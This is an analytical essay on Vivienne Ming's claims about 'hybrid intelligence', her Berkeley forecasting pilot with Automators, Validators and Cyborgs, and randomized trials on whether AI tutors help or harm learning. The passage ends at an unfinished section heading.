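# Vivienne Ming on how AI can weaken or strengthen human thinking

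## What Ming argues, and how the argument developed

Vivienne Ming is a theoretical neuroscientist and entrepreneur who has built machine-learning systems for about thirty years. In *Robot-Proof*, published in March 2026, and in related interviews, she argues that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can weaken or strengthen human thinking, depending on how people use them. She says people who let a chatbot answer for them slowly lose the habit of thinking problems through, while those who argue with it can reach better answers than a human or a machine alone. Ming calls what a person and an AI achieve together "hybrid intelligence", and she thinks the technology industry has neglected it.

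Her earlier work explains much of this. In a July 2019 Quartz essay, *Why I’m turning my son into a cyborg*, Ming describes her graduate project at Carnegie Mellon University, an algorithm that learned to make sense of recorded sounds. She and her advisor then applied it to cochlear implants, which restore some hearing to deaf people. In 2013 she wrote software for Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display, that told autistic children whether the person in front of them looked happy, sad or angry. She told Fox Business' *Fast Forward* that, as chief scientist of the hiring company Gild, she helped build an AI that searched 122 million people for job candidates. She concluded from that data that traits such as curiosity and resilience predict a career better than test scores or a famous school do, and she names the same traits when she describes who uses AI well.

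### The argument step by step

Ming starts from the claim that people keep their thinking skills by using them. She says in UC San Diego's *What Skills Do Humans Need to Become Robot Proof* that early childhood lays the foundations, and after that "a lot of it becomes maintenance and practice". She compares this to lifestyle, where a person's default over years matters, so one lazy question to a chatbot does no harm. Ming extends the claim as far as warning about dementia. Testing it would be slow, because researchers would have to follow the same people for a long time.

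She then argues that generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, can take over a whole mental task. Someone with a calculator still has to decide what to multiply and what the product means, whereas a chatbot user can paste in the question and get back the method, the working and a finished paragraph. It is easy to accept that the software can do this, but that alone does not show how people will use it.

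Ming also claims that most people stop looking around once they can get an answer for free. She calls this the Information-Exploration Paradox: people explore less as information becomes cheaper to get. (Her publisher prints it as "Informational-Exploration Paradox".) It is a paradox because people usually consume more of a thing when its price falls. For example, twenty years ago someone choosing a restaurant in a strange town might have asked at the hotel, walked down two streets reading menus, and found a place they had not been looking for. Now they take the first suggestion on their phone, although reading ten more would take almost no effort.

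Ming's figures for how many people behave like this vary. She told Worth, a magazine for business leaders and investors, that 95% of users fall on the wrong side of the line. She told UC San Diego that about 10% of the Berkeley students in her forecasting experiment fell on the right side. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), the write-up of that experiment, reports 21%, or 9 people out of 42. None of these numbers comes from a representative sample of AI users.

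Exploration matters to Ming because she distinguishes between well-posed and ill-posed problems. A problem is well-posed when people understand the question and know the answer, or at least the formula for finding it, as with working out the monthly payment on a loan. A problem is ill-posed when the question, the route to an answer or both are unclear, as when a family wonders what to do about a grandfather who can no longer quite manage alone. The family may not know whether the question is about money, medicine or who lives where. Ming says schools mostly train and grade children on well-posed problems, which a phone can now solve almost for free. Skill with ill-posed problems is what remains valuable, and a person who takes the first answer gets no practice at it.

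This argument depends on a forecast about AI as well as a fact about people. In *Vivienne Ming on hybrid collective intelligence, building cyborgs, meta-uncertainty*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast Thriving on Overload, Ming said that what AI systems do not know is infinite and that there "will always be a job there" for humans. Open questions may well be endless, but that doesn't mean people will stay better than machines at exploring them, and Ming offers little support for the claim that they will.

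Ming next argues that AI companies tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do by itself. A system that questions its user and holds back the answer must score worse on these tests because it isn't doing the work alone, so companies build tools that encourage people to be passive. Anyone can read what companies publish about their models to check whether they compete on solo performance. Her claim that this way of designing tools makes users passive is causal, and testing it takes a trial in which similar people work with differently designed tools. Ming also says that AI built only for autonomy is "a dead end for humanity", which is a judgement that no trial could settle.

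Ming ends by recommending that we put the difficulty back. She calls this "productive friction", meaning a question or an objection that a tool adds on purpose so that the user has to think. A writer can create it by making a habit of drafting a chapter and then telling the chatbot to attack it. Developers can also build it into the product by training a model to ask questions instead of answering them. The advice depends on the empirical claim that people who would otherwise make little effort will start thinking when something pushes them.

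Ming reports that more people began to argue with the AI when it withheld answers, which suggests that design can change behaviour. But she also says that the people who argue with a chatbot stand out for curiosity, intellectual humility (readiness to hear that one is wrong) and perspective-taking, and that they had these traits before they used it. If these traits mostly determine who argues, friction such as withholding answers will mainly help the people who needed it least. Her answer is that people can develop such traits, but slowly; she said on the August podcast that no lecture about courage will make anyone courageous.

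### The calculator objection

People also worried that calculators would ruin arithmetic, but mathematics did not collapse. Students did less long division and more of the mathematics that builds on it. On this view, chatbots only take over more advanced tasks and let people move on to harder ones, and anyone who says this time is different has to show why.

Ming has a chapter on this, titled "This is not the Industrial Revolution", and calls the comparison "lazy". She told UC San Diego that calculators took over low-level computation, but people then did other things with the results, so their minds stayed engaged. Current AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step jobs on their own, "will happily do all of it", leaving nothing to engage the user. She makes a parallel argument about jobs in *Becoming Robot-Proof*, an excerpt from the book. Optimists point out that automation turned weaving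 from a small craft into a vast industry with more work than before. Ming replies that AI replaces cognitive as well as physical labour and changes faster than schools and other institutions can adapt.

Ming's reply identifies a real difference between multiplying two numbers and writing a whole essay. But she also says that satellite navigation and algorithmic feeds have already changed how people think, in ways that researchers can measure. Navigation software also does a whole task, finding the route. If it has changed thinking as she describes, AI continues a trend and is less of a break than her phrase "historically new" suggests. The users she admires most also stay engaged while working with the same chatbots. Full automation lets people disengage but doesn't make them do so, so the case against the calculator comparison depends on how most people behave, which is the claim with the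 least reliable numbers.

Ming also rejects a milder form of the objection, which grants that AI takes over whole tasks but says these will be the dull ones, leaving people free for the interesting part. She writes in the excerpt that automating routine work mostly produces more routine work, unless someone designs the tool to help with creative work and prepares people to do it. She also says people learn from the dull part: "If you're not in the boring part, you don't understand the fun part."

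### Better after switching off

Ming set out her standard for judging a tool before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In the 2019 Quartz essay, she says her most important design rule is that people should be better while they use a technology and "should be better when you turn it off". A longer version of the essay in Next Nature specifies better "than where you started". By May 2025, *The Ethics of Empowerment* (2025), from the podcast Humanity at Scale, used the name "Better After Use" principle for the rule.

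Navigation software, for example, passes the first half of the test because a driver crosses an unfamiliar city faster with it than without it. It passes the second half if, after a year, the driver can get around the city without the phone, and fails if they have forgotten routes they once knew.

The Google Glass software is Ming's favourite example of a pass. Children wore the glasses in ordinary conversation, and by her account a Stanford team working on such systems found that the children read expressions better even with the glasses off. Her descriptions of the software have changed a little. The 2019 essay describes a display that names the emotion. In August 2025 Ming said "the right version" would detect when the child needed no help and stay quiet, because otherwise it becomes a crutch. In the Worth interview she says the tool supports social interaction and then "fades" as the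 children learn. Fading may have been a goal for the software that she later came to describe as an existing feature.

Some of Ming's own inventions cannot pass her test, since a cochlear implant does not improve anyone's hearing once it is switched off. Ming allows for this. She says a crutch is sometimes not a bad thing where a person has truly lost an ability, and a companion rule is that designers should not replace what people can already do for themselves. A harder problem is that the test, as worded in Next Nature, compares people only with their earlier selves. If a pupil is somewhat better at algebra after a year with an AI tutor, the tutor passes, even though the pupil might have learned twice as much from ordinary homework. Only a comparison with similar pupils who had no tutor would show this.

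### What Ming means by "cyborg"

In graduate school, Ming used to tell people that she wanted to build cyborgs, and she recalls that they edged away. She meant the word in its usual sense, a human body joined to a machine. The 2019 essay uses it for someone who has a device, such as her son, who has an AI-driven insulin pump and glasses that read facial expressions. The essay then discusses brain implants and headbands that stimulate the brain with electric current.

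By August 2025 Ming was also using "cyborg" in a second sense, which she credited to other people. Researchers at Harvard had watched management consultants from the Boston Consulting Group work with the chatbot GPT-4, and sorted them by how they used it. "Self-automators" handed over the task and accepted the result. "Centaurs", named after the half-human, half-horse creature, gave some tasks to the AI and did others themselves. "Cyborgs" worked with it on everything, challenging its answers and trying again. (Harvard's D^3, a research institute, lists a later write-up of the work by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, dated December 2025.) Ming said on the podcast that the cyborgs got the best results.

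Published accounts of the Harvard work are less flattering to cyborgs. AllMind's short summary of the research, *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, reports that centaurs had the highest accuracy, while cyborgs and centaurs wrote the most persuasive reports. The researchers' own article in Fortune (2026) adds that cyborgs sometimes asked the AI to check its work and then believed it when it confidently defended a wrong answer. Cyborgs made up 60% of the 244 consultants, compared with Ming's figure of 5% of users. The consultants were a select group doing their own kind of work, and the two projects may define cyborgs differently.

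In her forecasting experiment Ming sorted people into groups of her own, after watching how they worked:

- An Automator asks the AI for an answer and submits it with little added thought.
- A Validator already has a guess and uses the AI to confirm it.
- A Cyborg reasons back and forth with the AI, each challenging the other.

Ming has used the example of predicting the price of oil in six months. An Automator copies the model's figure. A Validator who expects a rise asks for reasons to expect one. A Cyborg asks what could upset the forecast, drops an idea when the model's answer is that the data don't support it, and tries another. This list no longer includes the centaur. Yet Ming also reports that in the Cyborg pairs, the human tended to explore the ill-posed parts of a question while the model handled the well-posed, data-heavy parts, which is close to a centaur's division of labour.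 That division is also hard to reconcile with her insistence that people must stay in the boring part. Her evidence on this point is process notes from nine people, too few to settle it.

### From devices to habits

Ming has consistently rejected both utopian and apocalyptic predictions about AI. She told Fox Business that she was "neither a pessimist nor a utopianist", and called the fear of evil AIs taking over the world "a bit farcical". Speaking to UC San Diego, she mocked what she calls the "imagination disease", the belief that a perfect world will arrive because someone can imagine it, and was just as dismissive of the story in which AI takes every job and destroys everyone. But in the book excerpt, she warns of "catastrophic" results if technology keeps outpacing culture. She has in mind a social catastrophe, in which the work of a few people is worth more than an AI's and the work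 of most is worth far less.

Her explanation of that divide has changed. In 2019 her concern was access. She worried that rich parents would buy their children better memories, and that the people most able to use the new devices would need them least. In the Worth interview she says the divide "isn't education, access, or even raw intelligence" but a set of habits. Everyone has much the same chatbot, and the divide comes from how they use it.

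Ming's intended audience also widened. In August 2025 she was announcing her book as *How to Robot-Proof Your Kids* and spoke mostly about pupils and about tutors that hand out answers. In a series of social media posts that November, Ming (2025) raised the problem of AI that is "too…nice" and said that AI can make a better world only if its makers design it to augment human creativity. The book came out under a title that doesn't mention children. When Kalb (2026) asked her about it on 18 March, in *Q&A with Vivienne Ming*, she described it as the story she had been living for thirty years.

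Ming had been citing other people's studies, but with the book she began citing her own experiment, often in stronger terms than the July 2026 write-up uses. The paper describes the experiment as a pilot and its comparisons between Automators, Validators and Cyborgs as descriptive, not causal. Ming told Worth that Automators and Validators both do worse with AI than without it, which contradicts the paper's finding that Automators forecast more accurately than people who had no AI.

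## The forecasting experiment: three ways of using AI

Ming's evidence that a person and an AI can do better together than either alone comes mainly from one pilot, which she wrote up in July 2026. She recruited 108 adults by flyer in Berkeley, California, and paid them $20 for each of three sessions. Thirty used a Socratic model, which asks questions and withholds answers, and she reports their results separately. The main pool was the other 78 people (42 Berkeley students and 36 adults from the wider community), who worked in 26 teams of three.

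Twelve teams worked without AI. Each of the other 14 had one of four language models: a version of Llama 3.1 or Qwen3 small enough to run on a laptop, or the much larger GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Pro. Each team forecast ten questions that Ming drew at random from a pool of 30 on Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on future events. The questions were about economics, business and international relations, and all settled between November 2025 and January 2026. Teammates discussed the questions, but each person entered their own probabilities. The four models also forecast all 30 questions with no human involved.

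Polymarket gave Ming both the questions and a benchmark. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens and trades at 80 cents, the market's estimate of the event's probability is 80%. Live questions also suit a test of AI because a model can't have memorised an outcome that hasn't happened yet, and scoring the forecasts doesn't require anyone to grade essays that AI has made fluent.

After the sessions, Ming used records of how the 42 AI users had worked to sort them into Automators, Validators and Cyborgs. She doesn't give the sorting rules or say whether the person who applied them already knew the scores.

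### The scores

Ming measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each question, she took the gap between the probability a person gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), squared it, and averaged the squares:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here p is the forecast, o is the outcome and N is the number of questions. She then multiplied by 100, so scores run from 0 to 100 and lower is better. Someone who always gives the true outcome 80% is off by 0.2, which squares to 0.04 and gives a score of 4, close to the Cyborgs' 3.8. Someone who always gives it 62% scores about 14.4, close to the 14.7 of people without AI. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Giving 80% to the wrong outcome scores 64 on that question, whereas saying 50% always scores 25.

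| Forecaster | Number | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | – | 3.5 | – |
| Cyborgs | 9 people | 3.8 | 3.5 to 4.1 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro alone | 2 models | 4.6 each | – |
| All four models alone | 4 models | 5.5 | – |
| Automators | 24 people | 10.4 | 9.7 to 11.0 |
| People without AI | 35 people | 14.7 | 14.4 to 15.0 |
| Validators | 9 people | 31.7 | 20.6 to 42.7 |

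(There are 35 people without AI, not 36, because Ming dropped one whose score came out below zero. An average of squares can't be negative, so something had gone wrong with that record.)

The 42 AI users average about 13.6, only slightly better than people with no AI and far worse than the AI by itself. Nine of them forecast almost as well as the market, while another nine would have done better by answering 50% to every question, so the average alone is a misleading measure of how much the AI helped.

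The Automators scored 10.4, worse than even the weakest model, Llama 3.1, which scored 7.1 alone. This is odd, because if they copied the model's answers, they should have scored about the same as the models. Perhaps they asked hasty questions and got worse forecasts than Ming did when she ran the models herself, or perhaps they changed the numbers. Ming writes in one place that people who deferred to the model matched it, but the scores support her statement elsewhere that they were less accurate.

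### Which people became Cyborgs

In the first session, participants took two reasoning tests and filled in questionnaires on curiosity, resilience, personality, perspective-taking and intellectual humility. Ming then looked at which traits correlated with forecasting accuracy. Lower Brier scores mean more accurate forecasts, so a negative correlation in the table below means that people with more of the trait tended to forecast better. The last column shows the gap between Cyborgs and other AI users in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically vary.

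| Trait | Correlation with error, without AI | Correlation with error, with AI | Cyborgs' lead over other AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | about −0.45 | −0.10 | 1.7 |
| Fluid reasoning | about −0.45 | −0.08 | 1.5 |
| Perspective-taking | about −0.45 | −0.32 | 3.2 |
| Curiosity | about −0.45 | −0.26 | 4.0 |
| Intellectual humility | −0.66 | −0.25 | 4.1 |

Ming thinks AI brings everyone up to a minimum level of accuracy, so raw ability stops mattering and "collaborative" traits decide who does better than that. The correlations only weakly support this. Among AI users, only perspective-taking had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy, and only just (p = 0.04), which is weak evidence given that she tested several traits. Curiosity, humility and perspective-taking all correlated more strongly with accuracy among people who worked without AI. Even the weakening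 of the correlation for general ability, from −0.45 to −0.10, could be due to chance, since a standard test of that difference in groups of this size gives a p-value of about 0.11.

The gaps of three or four standard deviations in the last column mean that the Cyborgs and the rest barely overlapped on these questionnaires. But the Cyborgs also led by 1.7 standard deviations on the reasoning tests, which would put the average Cyborg above roughly 95% of the other AI users in general ability. Ming told Worth that the divide isn't "even raw intelligence", but her data don't support that, and she listed fluid intelligence among its predictors in the same interview. Ability can separate the Cyborgs from the other AI users and still correlate only weakly with accuracy across all 42 people, because the Validators' errors were so large that they dominate the correlation.

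The paper's title also contrasts human capital with "model benchmarks", and Ming told UC San Diego that it "didn't matter" whether people had a cutting-edge model or a small open one. She doesn't publish AI users' scores by model. In the paper, she argues by analogy, treating reasoning tests as the human counterpart of benchmarks and reporting that these tests didn't predict who did well with AI. That finding is about people, so it doesn't show whether a Cyborg using Gemini would outperform a Cyborg using Llama.

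### What Ming has said in public

Ming gave interviewers figures of 5% and 10% for the share of Cyborgs, both well below the paper's 21%. She wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the pattern emerged in 5% to 10% of teams, according to long extracts in Slashdot's *Is AI Cannibalizing Human Intelligence?*. *AI's cyborg problem* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the same range as Ming's estimate for the general population, which is a different quantity and can't be estimated from Berkeley volunteers. One team out of 14 is 7% and three teams are 21%, so she may have counted fewer Cyborg teams when she first described the results. She doesn't explain the difference in the paper.

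The contradiction about Automators matters more. Ming told Worth that they did worse with AI, but in the paper they scored more than four points better than people without it, a gap far too large to be chance by her own test. Her Journal essay was more accurate in saying that these teams did no better than the AI alone. The public accounts of Validators are, if anything, too mild. The essay and Lichtenberg's article both say that Validators did worse than the AI, but they also did worse than people who had no help.

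Ming writes in the paper that Cyborgs "matched or exceeded" Polymarket, but their average error was 3.8 and the market's was 3.5. Lichtenberg's more cautious phrase, "roughly on par", is fair, because the interval around the Cyborgs' average just reaches 3.5 and some individuals may have beaten the market. The claim that Cyborgs beat AI is also weaker than it sounds. Their average error was lower than that of each of the four models, but when Ming compared them with the models as a group, the p-value was 0.06, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance.

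### How much the pilot can show

There are only nine Cyborgs, and they may not be nine independent cases. The three groups have 24, 9 and 9 members, all multiples of three, which is consistent with Ming having sorted whole teams of three. If she did, the Cyborg result rests on three teams. Teammates answered the same ten questions after the same discussion, so one persuasive member could pull all three towards a good or bad forecast. Ming nonetheless treats each person as a separate data point, which makes her intervals too narrow. A team could also draw ten easy questions, and with only three teams, that luck is unlikely to average out.

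The scores are also strangely alike. The interval for people without AI implies that a typical person scored within about a point of the group's average. Yet putting 70% on the wrong outcome of a single question, instead of the right one, adds four points to a ten-question score, so real forecasters should differ by more than this. Ming lists the low variance among the study's limitations because it inflates the standardised gaps between groups, but she doesn't explain why the variance is so low.

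Ming also doesn't report assigning teams to AI at random. The pool had 42 students and 36 community adults, and 42 people worked with AI while 36 worked without it. The match may be a coincidence, but if the students were the ones who got AI, every comparison between people with and without it also compares Berkeley students with community adults.

Polymarket's prices are public, and Ming doesn't mention anything that stopped participants from looking them up. A participant who was curious enough to check the market and humble enough to trust it would score very close to 3.5.

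Participants chose how to use the AI, and the Cyborgs, who argued with it, were also more curious and better at reasoning. They might have forecast well however they used the chatbot, and an Automator who copied their habits might gain nothing. Ming acknowledges this in the paper.

The pilot provides no evidence on the other half of her argument, that handing questions to AI weakens people. The Automators scored low while using AI badly, which doesn't show that they had lost any skill. To test for that, she would have had to take the AI away afterwards and see whether they forecast worse than similar people who had never had it.

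Ming calls the work hypothesis-generating and says she is preparing a larger replication. She plans to register the definitions of the styles and a combined measure of human capital in advance, assign people to styles where feasible, and fix when each forecast is made relative to when the market price is recorded. Timing matters because prices move with the news, so a team that forecasts two days after Ming records the price has an unfair advantage over the market. Assigning people to styles would do the most to settle the argument. The popular version of the findings hasn't changed much. In the show notes to a September podcast, *What Makes Humans Remarkable in the Age of AI with Vivienne Ming*, Kawasaki (2026) still credits a "small group" of Berkeley students with getting the most out of AI.

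### Other evidence on people working with AI

Ming's overall average fits earlier research. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most used older kinds of AI that classify or predict rather than converse. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an October update from the same research group, found the same pattern. People with AI beat people without it by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 comparisons, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

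The effect of combining people with AI seems to depend heavily on which is stronger alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 data, combining the two raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations where the human was better to begin with and lowered it by 0.54 where the AI was better. In Ming's pilot the AI was clearly better, with the models scoring 5.5 and unaided people 14.7 (lower is better). Her Cyborgs would therefore be an exception to a fairly general rule. The exception could be real, because an average over everyone in an experiment will hide a gifted minority, and results in this field vary enormously from study to study.

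Research on forecasting gives mixed results. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared how well 346 managers, three investors with MBAs and a range of AI models predicted which of 30 Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.45 for the best human, an investor. Merging their two rankings gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than the model's alone. But the researchers merged the rankings afterwards, so the investor had no chance to argue with the model, which Ming thinks makes the difference.

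People did add something in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, a study by Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026). The researchers let people trade alongside software agents in small markets on whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. The mixed markets generally did as well as or better than markets of agents alone, except in marketing and education. The agents were trained on past replications and couldn't hold a conversation, so the benefit came from pooling their information with people's.

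A lack of feedback may explain some of the disappointing results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the 74 studies in the earlier meta-analysis and found that teams tended to do better when people learned how their decisions had turned out. The AI's explanations were associated with gains only when people also got that feedback. Ming's forecasters had an hour to answer ten questions whose outcomes would only be known later, so they couldn't find out during the session whether arguing with the model was making them more accurate or just more confident.

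### Stronger AI forecasters

In the pilot, the Cyborgs beat the best models by 0.8 of a point. That is equivalent to the difference between consistently giving the true outcome a 79% probability and giving it a little over 80%. The models would need to improve only slightly to catch up, and they have improved quickly.

In December 2025, while Ming's forecasting questions were still being resolved, *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) cited a public tournament in which expert humans beat AI systems by a significant margin. By about July 2026, the blog Astral Codex Ten judged that the best human forecasters and the best bots were too close to rank. Humans had taken the top two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, and a bot had come third. If the trend continued, bots would be well ahead of the best humans within a year.

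Those bots run a model through a long research routine rather than asking it a single question. One read more than 200 sources in five minutes, at a cost of $8, to produce a single forecast. Metaculus has estimated that such a routine helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model. Ming doesn't describe a routine like this for her AI-only baseline, so an AI with one might have matched the Cyborgs even at the time.

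Cyborgs would get the better AI too, but this creates a problem for Ming's argument. If the choice of model barely matters to a Cyborg, as she says, then a stronger model won't reduce the Cyborg's error of 3.8, and the AI working alone will be more accurate once its own error drops below that. If a stronger model does help, then benchmarks matter to hybrid intelligence after all.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, expect that AI will never do much better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because those events depend so much on chance. If they are right, Cyborgs and unaided AI will probably both end up about as accurate as the market, so the lead Ming measured probably won't last on short-term questions with a clear yes or no. Her case for Cyborgs would be stronger on ill-posed problems, where someone first has to work out what to ask. The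 pilot didn't test these, because every question came from Polymarket with its wording and deadline already set.

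## Trials of AI that gives answers and AI that withholds them

Ming's pilot tried to build productive friction into a product by giving 30 people, in ten teams, a Socratic model, which was a small open model retrained to withhold answers. Ming reports that 30% of them became Cyborgs, compared with 21% in the main pool, and that they forecast almost as well as the other Cyborgs (4.2 against 3.8, where lower is better). The model did not help the people she calls would-be Automators. With no answers to copy, they scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI, whereas Automators with an ordinary model had scored 10.4. Users rated their satisfaction at about 1 to 2 out of 10.

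Ming has publicly described a bigger change, telling UC San Diego that "twice as many" students began arguing with the model and Worth that it was more than twice as many. The percentages in the paper correspond to a rise from 9 people out of 42 to 9 out of 30, an increase of two fifths in the share. On a standard test, a gap at least that large would occur about four times in ten by chance alone. If Ming sorted whole teams, as the group sizes suggest, she is comparing three teams out of 14 with three out of ten.

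She also told Worth that the Socratic model "produces the highest average hybrid intelligence we've measured". The paper doesn't report an average for this pool or how many of the 21 people who weren't Cyborgs were Validators. If Validators did as badly here as in the main pool (31.7), the average would be 11.7 with no Validators, 13.4 with three and about 15 with six. The main pool averaged about 13.6, so the claim would be true with up to three Validators and false with four or more. If the proportions matched the main pool's, there would be about six. Validators might do better with a model that won't confirm their guess, so Ming could still be right. But even 11.7 is much worse than the 7.1 that the weakest ordinary model scored working alone.

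Ming didn't test people again later, so these results don't show whether anyone learned anything. A would-be Automator who struggled through ten questions may have become a slightly better forecaster, and that practice could have been worth a worse score that day.

### Why Ming thinks tutors should withhold answers

Ming's case for withholding answers comes mostly from education. In Alchemist Accelerator's *How to Use AI to Build Better Thinkers, Teams, & Companies* (2026), a podcast interview, she calls it a golden rule that if an AI tutor ever gives students the answers, "they never learn anything". She reasons that working through well-posed problems changes how people think, in a way they need for ill-posed ones. A phone can factorise a polynomial, so the exercise is only worth doing for its effect on the student, and a tutor that supplies the factors removes that effect. Ming's ideal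 tutor would tell a student that some people say X and others say Y, suggest something to read about each, and ask what would follow if X were true.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes a similar argument, that people learn a skill partly through effort, so an assistant that removes the effort also removes some of the learning. But the paper limits this to people who are still learning the skill. An experienced programmer is a beginner with an unfamiliar tool, and a student may already be an expert at something. On this view, a chatbot that answers every request with a question would help a beginner but mostly annoy an expert.

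Ming also thinks people avoid useful effort even when it carries no penalty. Her main evidence is a study of university discussion forums she did with her wife, Norma Ming. As she tells it on the podcast, students got full credit just for taking part. The B students repeated what they had heard in class, while the A students tried ideas out, for example by applying a lesson about car workers' unions to nurses. They were often wrong, in this case because nurses are different, but they learned from it. Most students who passed wouldn't risk this, and Ming told Worth that they "were afraid to be wrong in public".

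Ming and Ming's original paper, *Visualizing and Assessing Knowledge from Unstructured Student Writing*, measured something narrower. It applied topic models to posts from an introductory biology course and a graduate economics course. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each post as a mixture of those groups. These mixtures predicted students' final grades significantly better than chance. A topic model can detect that a student brought nurses into a discussion of car workers, but not whether the student was wrong or afraid. Ming also says on the podcast that exploring predicted earlier graduation and better-paid first jobs. Neither result is in the paper's abstract, though she says she also studied other groups.

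Her reading of the forums is plausible, but strong students may explore because they already understand the basics. If so, pushing a struggling student to explore won't raise their grade.

### What people know once the AI is gone

To find out whether getting answers from AI stops people learning, researchers have to test them without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Some students practised without AI, some used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, and some used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints. Grades on the practice problems were 48% higher with the ordinary version than without AI, and 127% higher with the hint-giving version. When the students then worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had practised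 without AI, while those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as that group.

This is the best evidence for withholding answers, because the researchers decided which tool each student got. But they also gave the hint-giving version the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, so the two versions differed in the information they had as well as in whether they gave answers. Some of the harm from the ordinary version may have come from its errors. Ming said on the podcast that Socratic tutors are the only kind whose students outperform students without AI, but in this trial the hints only prevented a loss, leaving students level with those who had no AI.

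Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers who were new to Trio, a library of ready-made code for Python. The programmers had 35 minutes for two short tasks, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67% (InfoQ, 2026). That gap of 17 percentage points means a quarter fewer marks, a larger drop than the 17% in the Turkish trial. The assistant's users weren't significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

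The researchers also watched recordings of the assistant's users and found six styles of working:

| What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
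| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking the AI to find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The spread from 24% to 86% supports Ming's view that how people use AI matters a great deal. It doesn't support her golden rule, because the two best performers took the whole answer first and studied it afterwards. The worst performers sent the assistant between five and 15 messages each, so a long exchange with a chatbot isn't necessarily a thoughtful one. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may have asked better questions.

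A third trial directly contradicts the golden rule. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use ordinary ChatGPT without restrictions. On a test immediately afterwards, which everyone took without AI, that group got about 63% of the questions right, compared with 56% for the rest. A week later they were still five points ahead. Both gaps equal 0.27 standard deviations. The students who had been allowed AI also wrote clearer and more relevant essays a week later, when nobody could use it.

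These students most often asked ChatGPT to explain something, and the group as a whole spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. About half of those who used AI worked with it, while a third had it do the work for them. The students who had it do the work wrote essays 0.54 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but a week later, when they no longer had AI, their advantage was 0.02. They resemble Ming's Automators, but their test scores didn't fall below those of students who had no AI, so the trial provides no evidence that using AI left them worse off.

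The same gains may not appear everywhere. Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to cheat on the first test, which may explain up to a third of their lead on it. Students with the lowest grades gained almost nothing. The students also worked in a supervised lab for a fixed hour, so they had little reason to rush. At home, a student who finishes an essay in ten minutes can do something else, and Contractor and Reyes warn that AI could then reduce learning overall.

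Ming had no part in these three trials, so they are independent tests of her ideas. Of the three, her paper cites only Shen and Tamkin, to support the view that people's ability to collaborate determines how much they gain from AI. The wider evidence is more favorable to AI than she is. Contractor and Reyes also collected 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Learners often did worse when the AI could do the practice for them and better when it acted as a coach. Many of those experiments used specially designed tools, though, so the average doesn't describe what happens when a teenager uses a chatbot alone.

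### AI in regular courses

Studies of AI in regular teaching have also had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes report that teacher-guided practice with a chatbot raised test scores by 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations, and that an AI tutor based on the course text raised exam performance by 0.34 standard deviations. They also describe a 2026 study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework scores but lowered exam performance. The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually quickly and scored highly on it, which suggests that they had the AI do it.

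One of the successful programmes, after-school English classes in Nigeria, used Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot, with teachers guiding the sessions. The trials would support Ming's argument more clearly if the successful tools had all withheld answers and the harmful one had given them. Contractor and Reyes also cite a trial in which guided study with AI worked better than unguided access. Guidance may therefore matter as well as what the tool withholds, and comparing such different programmes can't separate their effects.

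The trials' results are more consistent on who benefits. At Middlebury, the weakest students gained least. Microsoft's December 2025 evidence review, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, reports that students who were already doing well gained most from the Nigerian programme, and that the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish trial harmed the weakest students most. Ming worries that AI will most help the people who need it least, and these results suggest that well-run tutoring could have that effect too.

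### If students don't want the friction

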